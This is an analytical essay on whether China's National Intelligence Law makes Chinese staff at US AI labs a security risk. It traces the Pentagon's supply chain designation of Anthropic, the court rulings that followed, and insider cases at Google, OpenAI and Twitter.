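Clarke would probably warn against relying on any of this. In the same post, Clarke lists Chinese criminal provisions and calls them labels that officials can choose from. Clarke also doubts that anyone in the system would parse a conjunction if the state wanted to punish someone. The text shows fairly well what officials claim they may demand, but it is a poor guide to where they would stop.

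### Making a rule and enforcing it

Both readings are easier to judge if a state's power to make rules is separated from its power to enforce them. International law is fairly permissive about a state making rules for conduct abroad, especially its own citizens' conduct, but strict about enforcing them there. Cheng, a researcher at a Taiwanese university, traces this limit to the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which an international court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Without it, a state must wait to enforce such a rule until the person, or the person's property, comes within its reach.

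China can therefore tell a citizen in California to help its intelligence agencies, and merely having that rule doesn't necessarily break international law. But China cannot lawfully send an officer to question that person, search their flat or detain them for obstruction. Acting through a private club or association doesn't necessarily make these acts lawful, because a state is responsible for proxies who act on its instructions.

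Extradition is the lawful way around this limit, but it would rarely work here. Requests usually fail unless the conduct is a crime in both countries, and refusing to spy on an employer is not a crime in the United States, which also has no extradition treaty with China. For an engineer at a lab in London or Paris, human rights law adds another barrier. Cheng notes that in *Liu v. Poland*, the European Court of Human Rights held that Poland could not rely on China's informal assurances about a suspect's treatment, given the general situation of torture and ill-treatment in Chinese detention.

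If the engineer complies, however, the United States can readily prosecute. Economic espionage for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 15 days in detention under China's intelligence law. Someone who weighed only the legal penalties would refuse, report the approach and avoid travelling to China.

But China doesn't always respect the limit on enforcement. It has set up unregistered police stations in other countries and tried to return people by force, according to Cheng. Yang adds that state security officials have travelled to the United States to harass followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. These operations show that officers can reach people abroad. They rely on secrecy and intimidation, so they depend little on whether a particular statute applies in California.

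### The objection that the law hardly matters

Paul Haswell, a Hong Kong partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, told Yang that the territorial question was "a red herring" because people who refuse a request from the Chinese state will face consequences whatever the law says. Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who runs the translation site China Law Translate, reached a similar conclusion, although he read the law as largely defensive, the opposite of Tanner's view. He thought the text was the wrong thing to worry about because the party-state's power over people doesn't come from it.

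Sinopsis explains why the law still gets so much attention. Governments that want to warn the public about China can cite a published statute far more easily than they can explain how the party works or disclose classified incidents. That makes Article 7 convenient shorthand, but a reader who takes it literally will look for people with Chinese passports, when the danger it stands for may lie elsewhere.

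The FCC's order distinguished legal pressure, such as the intelligence law, from "extra-legal" pressure through subsidies, unions, threats and coercion. Extra-legal pressure on an engineer abroad takes several forms, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Relatives, exit bans and passports

The most direct way to reach the engineer is through relatives in China. An officer identifies the engineer's parents, visits them or calls them in, and lets them pass on the message. The officer may never speak to the engineer. Carlsson considers citizenship less important in practice because family ties and property in China can be used equally well to pressure someone who has naturalised elsewhere.

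Chinese officials have used relatives to put pressure on people abroad. In 2017 a team working for the Chinese government brought the 82-year-old father of Xu Jin, a former Wuhan official, to New Jersey to press Xu to return to China. A Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the campaign against Xu in 2023. For a 2024 report, Amnesty International interviewed 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong in Europe and North America, and some said officials had threatened their families at home after the students joined protests or criticised the government. The court case is strong evidence because it was tested at trial. Amnesty's sample was small and not random, so the interviews can show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

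In both cases officials wanted to bring someone home or silence them. Neither case shows officials using a relative to get a company's secrets. Officials could easily put the same pressure on an engineer to steal secrets, but this would be riskier for the officer involved, because the theft would require the engineer's continuing cooperation and a frightened engineer can go to the FBI.

An exit ban stops someone from leaving China. An intelligence officer can wait for an employee who lives abroad to visit, have the border police stop them at the airport, and let them know that the ban could be lifted if they cooperate. Under the 2023 version of the Counterespionage Law, the Ministry of State Security can bar citizens from leaving if it thinks they might endanger national security once abroad. Other rules let the authorities stop foreigners from leaving if they are involved in criminal or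 civil cases.

American citizenship gives limited protection to people who travel to China. In 2018 Victor and Cynthia Liu, two American citizens, flew there with their mother to visit a sick grandfather. Police detained the mother and stopped the siblings from leaving. The family and American officials said the aim was to make their father, a fugitive former banker, return to China. China's foreign ministry said they were suspected of economic crimes. The siblings got home in September 2021, more than three years later. The case is well documented, though it again involved pursuit of a fugitive rather than technology.

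China has also restricted AI researchers' travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs in China to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Soon afterwards The Information, a technology news site, reported that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had been made to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and concerned people employed in China. But they suggest that Beijing regards what AI researchers know as a national asset, and an official who takes that view could decide that a visiting engineer from an American lab should not be allowed to leave.

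Chinese officials can put pressure on citizens abroad through their **passports**. A Chinese citizen on a work visa needs a valid passport to travel and maintain their immigration status, and only a Chinese consulate can renew it. The best-documented refusals involve Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority from Xinjiang. Rights groups have collected many accounts of consulates refusing to renew Uyghurs' passports and telling them to return to China to apply. This pressure mainly affects people who are still Chinese citizens. A naturalised American has no Chinese passport to renew, but still needs China's permission to enter the country and see family there.

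Even formal renunciation of Chinese nationality may not settle whether the duty applies. Carlsson describes the case of Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who, according to the Chinese authorities, has regained Chinese citizenship. Gui published books critical of China's leaders, which made him a more obvious target than an engineer. But his case shows that the state may dispute a person's nationality if it wants them badly enough, even though Article 9 of the Nationality Law is supposed to remove Chinese nationality automatically.

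### Business, talent programmes, money and loyalty

Officials can use **business interests** to apply pressure without making a threat, for example by granting or withholding a licence, a loan or a contract for a company that the engineer's family owns. The FCC's order describes good relations with the party as a condition of business success in China. Yang gives the example of Yahoo, an American company that handed over information about the emails of the journalist Shi Tao, whom a Chinese court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005. The case shows what a firm with operations in China may do under pressure. It is reasonable to think that an employee with a stake in a cousin's start-up might also give in, but this is an inference, and it applies to anyone with money in China, of any nationality.

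The best-known talent programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered researchers abroad salaries, laboratories and research funds to work in China, full-time or alongside an existing job. Joining such a programme is usually legal. The danger is that an applicant, invited by a recruiter, describes their expertise in detail and then receives a contract that may reward them for delivering work that belongs to someone else. Part-time contracts are the most awkward for an employer, because the researcher keeps their existing job and all its access.

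People without Chinese ancestry also join China's Thousand Talents programme. Charles Lieber, an American-born Harvard chemist, had a contract with a university in Wuhan worth up to $50,000 a month. In 2021 a jury convicted him of tax offences and of lying to federal investigators about his involvement in the programme. Prosecutors did not charge him with spying or stealing research, so the case is good evidence that the offers are large and that people hide them, but not that those who accept go on to steal.

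Chinese officers can also pay people outside any programme. They typically begin with a small payment for something harmless, such as a report drawn from public sources, then ask for more sensitive material once the target is used to the income and has something to hide. Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor convicted of espionage in 2025, received about $12,000 over 18 months. Wei was still a Chinese citizen when the spying began in February 2022. Wei became an American that May, but losing the duty in Article 7 evidently didn't end the arrangement, which continued until Wei's arrest in August 2023.

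**Appeals to loyalty** are the hardest to assess. Carlsson argues that China's leaders define who is Chinese by ethnicity, bloodline and heritage, potentially over several generations, and that people of Chinese origin therefore face a higher risk of surveillance and pressure. Some people do respond to such appeals. Alexander Ma, a former CIA officer born in Hong Kong who pleaded guilty to spying for China, told an undercover FBI agent that he wanted "the motherland" to succeed. But Ma had also taken $50,000 at one early meeting, so it is hard to know how much loyalty motivated him. Beijing's belief that an engineer in Seattle owes it something also doesn't mean the engineer is open to its appeals.

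### If pressure does the work

Most of these methods don't require the target to be a Chinese citizen. Passport renewal does, and exit bans are easier to impose on citizens, but foreign citizens can also be influenced through their relatives, property, money or ambition. A naturalised American who owns a flat in Shanghai and visits a sick mother there twice a year is much easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose parents have moved to Vancouver and who never goes back, even though only the Chinese citizen has a duty under Article 7. A company that decided whom to watch by passport would overlook the American.

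An AI company would do better to ask about specific risks than to screen by citizenship. It could ask whether employees have close family in China, whether they travel there and for how long, whether they have undisclosed income or a second appointment, and whether they are in debt. People born in China will answer yes to the first two questions far more often than others, so the questions aren't neutral in effect. But they do distinguish among people born in China, which citizenship can't. They would also identify a Saudi or Russian employee under pressure from a different government.

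Someone could accept nearly all of this and still think the law matters. A legal duty lets an intelligence officer present help as something every citizen owes, and refusal as something the engineer has to explain, instead of proposing something improper and hoping the engineer agrees. People brought up under a government may feel bound by its laws even where it can't enforce them. The law's secrecy rule also discourages an engineer from reporting the approach.

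The law may affect an engineer abroad more through family in China than through any duty placed on the engineer directly. It plainly covers parents who are Chinese citizens living in Chengdu. An officer can ask them to phone their child and pass on a request, and can treat their reluctance as obstruction. This version of the legal argument doesn't depend on the duty applying abroad or on the engineer being a Chinese citizen.

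The reply therefore shows that the law can add to the pressure on someone officials already have leverage over. It is much less persuasive about a Chinese citizen with no family, property or plans in China. An officer can cite the statute to an engineer in that position but has very little way to enforce it, so the engineer can ignore the request.

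## How governments have used the argument

American officials first cited the National Intelligence Law as an argument against Chinese companies. They later used it to warn American companies about their offices in China, and in 2026 the Pentagon cited it in reference to an American company's staff in the United States. At each step, Beijing had less direct control over the people who were supposed to obey the law.

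### From equipment makers to employees

Huawei was the best-known early target, and the FCC cited the law in its 2020 order against the company. In this kind of argument, the danger is the company itself, because Beijing could instruct the headquarters in Shenzhen to ship altered equipment or hand over data. The citizenship of individual staff hardly matters, since a Swedish technician could unknowingly install a compromised part.

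The two statutes that the Pentagon later used against Anthropic came out of similar worries about suppliers. Congress passed the older one in 2010, when senators feared that suppliers in a globalised technology industry could slip counterfeit or malicious code into military networks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* describes both that statute and the 2018 one as responses to foreign threats such as Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker ZTE and the Russian security firm Kaspersky. The government usually reserved the supply chain risk label for companies from adversarial countries, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and had never used it to punish a leading American technology firm.

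By 2023 American counterintelligence officials were also warning American companies about the law, but only as it affected their operations in China. That June, ODNI's National Counterintelligence and Security Center issued *Safeguarding Our Future*, a short bulletin on eight Chinese laws and their implications for business. Most of it concerns data. The Cybersecurity Law, for example, requires companies that run critical infrastructure to keep their data in China, where the intelligence services can get at it. A 2021 rule requires companies to report software flaws to the authorities, who may then exploit them before anyone else knows.

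The entry on the National Intelligence Law also includes a warning about "locally employed PRC nationals of U.S. companies". The centre gave a similar warning about the 2015 National Security Law, which might require Chinese staff to help with investigations that expose parts of an American company's operations.

The words "locally employed" limit the warning a great deal, because an accountant in an American firm's Shanghai office is in a very different position from an engineer in San Francisco. The accountant lives near the officer making the request, and the police can call the accountant in the same day. The firm's Chinese subsidiary also has to obey Chinese law, and the files may be on a server in the same office.

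The bulletin therefore only weakly supports a claim about staff in California. It isn't evidence against such a claim either, because the centre was writing for companies that do business in China and had little reason to discuss anyone else. The centre also told readers not to rely on the bulletin for legal analysis.

| Use of the law | Who would have to comply | Where they are | How Beijing could apply pressure |
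|---|---|---|---|
| FCC order against Huawei, 2020 | A Chinese company and its subsidiaries | Headquarters in China | Ownership, subsidies, access to the Chinese market |
| Counterintelligence bulletin, 2023 | American firms' offices and Chinese staff | China | Police powers over the office, its data and its staff |
| Pentagon declaration, 2026 | Chinese employees of an American lab | Mainly the United States | Relatives, property and trips home, for employees who have them |

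### The declaration of 17 March

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, made the argument about Anthropic's staff in a declaration dated 17 March 2026. Anthropic had asked a federal court in San Francisco to block the designation while its lawsuit went ahead, and the government was opposing that request. Curi (2026) reported the passage two days later in *Pentagon*, an article for Axios.

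Michael wrote that Anthropic relies on "a large number of foreign nationals", many of them Chinese, to develop and maintain its models. JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks* quotes him as writing that this "increases the degree of adversarial risk" if those employees comply with the National Intelligence Law.

It is hard to dispute that the risk goes up if employees help Chinese intelligence. But the sentence gives no headcount, incident or estimate of how likely anyone is to comply, so a judge can't use it to determine how much the risk goes up. It also counts all foreign nationals, although the law it cites binds only Chinese citizens, so the "large number" includes German engineers, for example, who add nothing to the risk that Michael described.

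Michael then accepted that other major American labs working with the Pentagon may have risks similar to Anthropic's, but said that their leaders' security assurances and record of trustworthy conduct reduce those risks. This comparison matters more than the sentence about the law, because in making it Michael concedes that Anthropic isn't unusual in employing Chinese researchers.

### A risk that every lab shares

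Suppose two labs each employ 200 Chinese researchers who have the same access to valuable systems and are equally likely to give in to an intelligence officer. Before any safeguards, the researchers' nationality adds the same risk at each lab. If one lab is still more dangerous, the difference has to come from something else, such as how tightly it limits access or how quickly it notices odd behaviour.

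Real labs won't be this evenly matched, and a lab with far more Chinese staff in sensitive jobs might have a bigger problem. Michael could have argued that Anthropic was such a lab, but he treated Chinese staff as something the labs had in common and made trust in management the deciding factor.

Whether trust can do that depends on what "trust" means. If OpenAI's leaders had shown the Pentagon that very few people could copy model weights, their assurances would be evidence of how likely an insider would be to succeed in stealing them. The Pentagon could ask Anthropic for the same evidence and compare the two companies.

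A company's agreement to the Pentagon's terms, which allow any lawful military use of its models, doesn't change how its employees respond to pressure on their families in China. If a Chinese engineer leaves Anthropic for OpenAI, an officer can still visit the engineer's parents in Chengdu, and the engineer still has to decide what to do when they phone.

A better reply for Michael would be that the Pentagon can't watch a lab's employees itself, so it depends on the lab's executives to tell it when something goes wrong. Executives who would hide a breach make every insider more dangerous, whatever the insider's nationality. This is a good reason to care about trust, but the Pentagon would need evidence about how Anthropic's executives handle security problems. Its evidence was mostly about how they had handled a contract negotiation and the press.

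### What the Pentagon already knew

The Pentagon had much more direct evidence about Anthropic's security. Its counterintelligence agency had already cleared the company for Top Secret work after an 18-month review. Such a review normally considers foreign ownership, control or influence. In June 2025, Claude received the highest federal cloud security authorisations for unclassified work. In July, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

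Anthropic presumably employed Chinese nationals throughout that period. The clearance doesn't prove they were harmless, since vetting can miss things, and clearing a company is not the same as investigating every researcher who works on its commercial models. But anyone who thinks Anthropic's workforce made it unacceptable in March 2026 has to explain why the Pentagon had found the company acceptable a few months earlier.

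The difference was the contract dispute. In January, Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its two remaining restrictions. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation.

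Michael wrote the supporting analysis, a four-page memo, the following Monday. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. He also objected to Anthropic's contract terms, its alleged demand for a role in approving operations, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and its leaders' questions about Claude's use in a military operation.

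None of these grounds concerns the nationality of Anthropic's employees. The file also contained a contractor's due diligence report from 26 February, but the court found no evidence in that report of the risks behind the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that Hegseth's letters to Congress cited advice that Anthropic's "restrictions on the use of its products and services" created national security risks. The declaration about foreign staff came two weeks after the designation, after Anthropic had sued.

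The timing in Michael's memo is also hard to reconcile with a risk that came mainly from staff. He wrote that Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an "unacceptable national security threat" during the contract talks, which lasted only a few months. A company's workforce rarely changes that much in so short a time, so if Chinese employees had been the main source of the risk, it would have been roughly as high at the start of the talks as at the end.

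The Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, the official one would expect to judge whether Chinese agencies were likely to recruit Anthropic's engineers. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did the assessment instead. He later explained that his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025, but the court ruled that this still broke the regulations.

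The 2010 statute also required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. If the concern had been foreign staff, one obvious alternative would have been for the Pentagon to ask Anthropic to let only cleared American citizens work on Claude Gov, the version for national security users. The court found no discussion of any alternative in the record.

### Judge Lin's ruling

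Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. By then the government no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with a model the Pentagon had deployed, and it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its only remaining argument was about "trust". Lin held that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. The statute covers covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

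Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To win on this point, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, and that those actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

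The government argued that it would have assessed the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin rejected this. The restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company, and no one had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Hegseth's announcement had also accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

Lin's finding of pretext, that the stated reasons were not the real ones, rested partly on timing. Hegseth announced the result one business day before Michael wrote the analysis. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model with cybersecurity uses, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Lin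 thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. It is also hard to reconcile with serious alarm about Anthropic's Chinese employees.

The government's reasons also shifted. In his declaration of 17 March, which raised the issue of foreign staff, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leadership would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updated models. Because he dropped the much more alarming claim so quickly, there is reason to give the passage about staff little weight without other evidence, though it could still be true.

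Judge Lin's 59-page order does not mention Anthropic's foreign staff or the National Intelligence Law. Lin had to decide whether the government had acted lawfully, and in Lin's account the government was relying on distrust of the company. Anthropic's supporters would therefore be wrong to cite the ruling as a finding that Chinese employees are safe.

Evidence of the company's good faith doesn't settle the question about employees either. Lin found no "articulable basis" to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, but an engineer secretly working for China's Ministry of State Security would be deceiving Anthropic as well as the Pentagon. The order contains only indirect evidence on that kind of sabotage. The Pentagon tested each new model and had also audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions. The government did not claim that the audit had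 found anything. That is mildly reassuring about sabotage, but it has no bearing on whether an employee might have copied research.

Lin found that Hegseth's designation under the 2010 statute was unlawful and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts with the company and buy from someone else. Thayer (2026), who sided with the government, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That objection also concerns the company's control of its product rather than who works there.

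Someone could accept all of Lin's findings and still want tighter checks on Chinese staff. To be consistent, the government would apply those checks at every frontier lab, because Michael himself has said the others may have similar risks. The government can also regulate access without designating Anthropic, as it did with its June 2026 export letter to the company.

### The second designation

In early September, OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) recorded that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk after Lin's ruling. Hegseth had made two designations in March. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that they rested on different statutes, and that Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 statute to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

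| | 2010 statute | 2018 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| What followed | Axios expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that an appeal is expected. The government had already appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

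The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could be enough to justify the designation.

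Katsas and Rao formed the majority in September. Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI disputes, gives a detailed account of their opinion in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 2018 statute covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that the definition doesn't require a bad motive. Katsas wrote that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

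The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, though it was reviewing a different designation. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. That finding is harder to accept because government lawyers wrote in a California filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model no matter what rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by agreeing to the term.

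The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the 2010 statute's narrower definition. In Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion, none of the court's grounds concerns foreign staff, so the Pentagon's victory there, like its defeat in California, doesn't show whether the argument about Chinese employees is right.

The majority's reading could still make that argument easier to use against other companies. An employee who might tamper with a model is clearly a "person" who may manipulate it, and judges who defer to the Pentagon would be unlikely to demand much proof. Since the other labs also employ Chinese researchers, the Pentagon could use the argument against whichever lab it next had a dispute with. Judge Karen Henderson made a related point in dissent, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national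 security threat".

Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

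A rehearing could make the claim about employees more important. Henderson read "manipulate" to mean intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. If the full court agrees, the Pentagon will need to identify someone likely to act that way. An engineer secretly working for Chinese intelligence would fit this much better than a company that openly states what it won't allow, but the Pentagon would need evidence that Anthropic's employees pose such a risk.

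## What known insider cases show

The Pentagon described no incident at Anthropic, so evidence of how insiders at AI companies behave must come from other firms. The case closest to the Pentagon's argument involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who stole AI secrets from Google while setting up a company in Shanghai. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage to benefit China's government, but the judge threw out those convictions for lack of proof and upheld only the theft convictions. In this and the other China-linked cases below, prosecutors pointed to jobs, money and business plans, but did not show that anyone had invoked the National Intelligence Law.

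### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. The job gave him access to confidential details of the chips, the machines and the software that connects them. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He copied text into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection.

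The trade secrets described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This knowledge is especially valuable in a country that can't freely buy the best American chips. The trade secrets did not include model weights.

Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. The job paid about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. That salary alone would be unlikely to tempt a Google engineer, so the title and stock were probably the attraction.

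By May 2023 Ding had also founded a company, Zhisuan, without telling Google. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing technology. A company document included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's platform. In December 2023 he prepared an application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China match international standards in computing infrastructure.

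Google missed the first year of Ding's uploads. In December 2023 it noticed a new one he had made from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office so that he appeared to be in California.

Google discovered the rest on 29 December, after learning that Ding had pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the uploads, which went back 19 months. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and the FBI searched his home on 6 January.

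Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected the files well enough for them to count as trade secrets, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. According to the indictment, only staff whose jobs related to the subject could see the secrets themselves. The jury rejected the defence's argument. But if the defence's figure is even roughly right, keeping Chinese citizens out of a few sensitive posts would have done little to protect many of the files Ding copied.

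### Why the espionage convictions fell

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. By trial, he faced seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Theft requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, while economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent working for one.

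Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in April 2025 that a foreign government didn't have to have sponsored or coordinated the theft for the charges to stand, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Prosecutors therefore didn't have to prove that anyone in Beijing had asked Ding for anything, only that he meant to help the Chinese state or knew that he would.

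Chhabria already doubted part of that case, calling it "dubious" that Ding wanted to benefit China's government rather than himself. He let the charges go to trial because of the strongest evidence, a Zhisuan memo about selling services to public universities and city governments.

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation. In *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The department said the evidence showed that Ding intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

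Prosecutors had charged Ding with thefts that ended in April 2023, but their evidence that he planned to work with state bodies came from that autumn. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes a hearing at which Chhabria told prosecutors, "You never linked" the two. They answered that a jury could reasonably infer that Ding had planned the partnerships as early as May 2022.

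Chhabria disagreed and threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

The acquittal doesn't prove that Ding didn't want to help the Chinese state. In December 2023, while preparing the talent programme application, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. Prosecutors might have had a stronger espionage case if they had presented that download to the jury as a separate theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences".

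On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, though each theft count carried up to ten years. Ding must also spend two years under supervision and pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives $2,500.

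Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding.

Chhabria also said before the trial that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, Chinese cases are overrepresented in court records because investigators look harder for them, which would affect any attempt to learn from prosecutions.

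### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at Meta before OpenAI hired him in July 2025. In a complaint it has not yet proved, the government accuses him of hiding a recorder in a room where OpenAI's executives discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government.

OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after someone had installed it, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and its contents were encrypted. Alfozan was not authorized to attend meetings in the room, but security cameras had recorded him near the room on several earlier dates.

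*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the other allegations. Alfozan had used a workplace tool to ask where executives sat and met. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife had asked how to build a "continuous audio recorder" and encrypt a memory card. Security staff found a second, similar recorder in his unattended bag on 5 October, the day he allegedly entered the room and seemed to check the back of the television.

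Prosecutors later described Alfozan's Saudi contacts in a memo asking the court to keep him in custody. A member of the royal family had been urging him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and wrote in May that the country needed him more than America did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors take as agreement, but said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, ABC News reported. A note called "Riyadh tasks" listed finding a flat and a job for his wife.

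These messages are about a job, and an engineer can discuss a job in Riyadh without spying for the Saudi government. A Saudi military official also allegedly bought plane tickets for Alfozan's family after the arrest, which suggests state involvement more strongly. But a government might help a citizen's family get home after an arrest without having ordered the crime.

The charge is unlawful interception of conversations, not espionage, and carries up to five years in prison, but prosecutors warned that "additional serious charges" were possible. OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

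The lawyer for a Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI said his client "came to the US with a dream" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*). By late November the man was free on bond, and his lawyer was looking forward to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

### The Saudi recruits at Twitter

Prosecutors have proved that Saudi officials recruited an insider at an American technology company. In 2014 and 2015, the officials cultivated two Twitter employees who could look up users' private details, which can expose anonymous critics. Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, managed Twitter's partnerships with prominent people in the Middle East. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer who helped keep the site running.

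An aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, gave Abouammo a luxury watch. Abouammo later received at least $200,000 through a bank account in Lebanon. Prosecutors said he looked up the account details of a well-known critic of the royal family.

Alzabarah had no work reason to look at user data, but prosecutors say he accessed the details of more than 6,000 accounts. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him in December 2015, so American prosecutors could not try him on the charges they filed.

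In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, committing fraud, laundering money and falsifying a record. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court refused to rehear his case in March 2025, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix* (2025). He then went to the Supreme Court over where the government could try him for falsifying the record, not over whether he had worked for Saudi officials.

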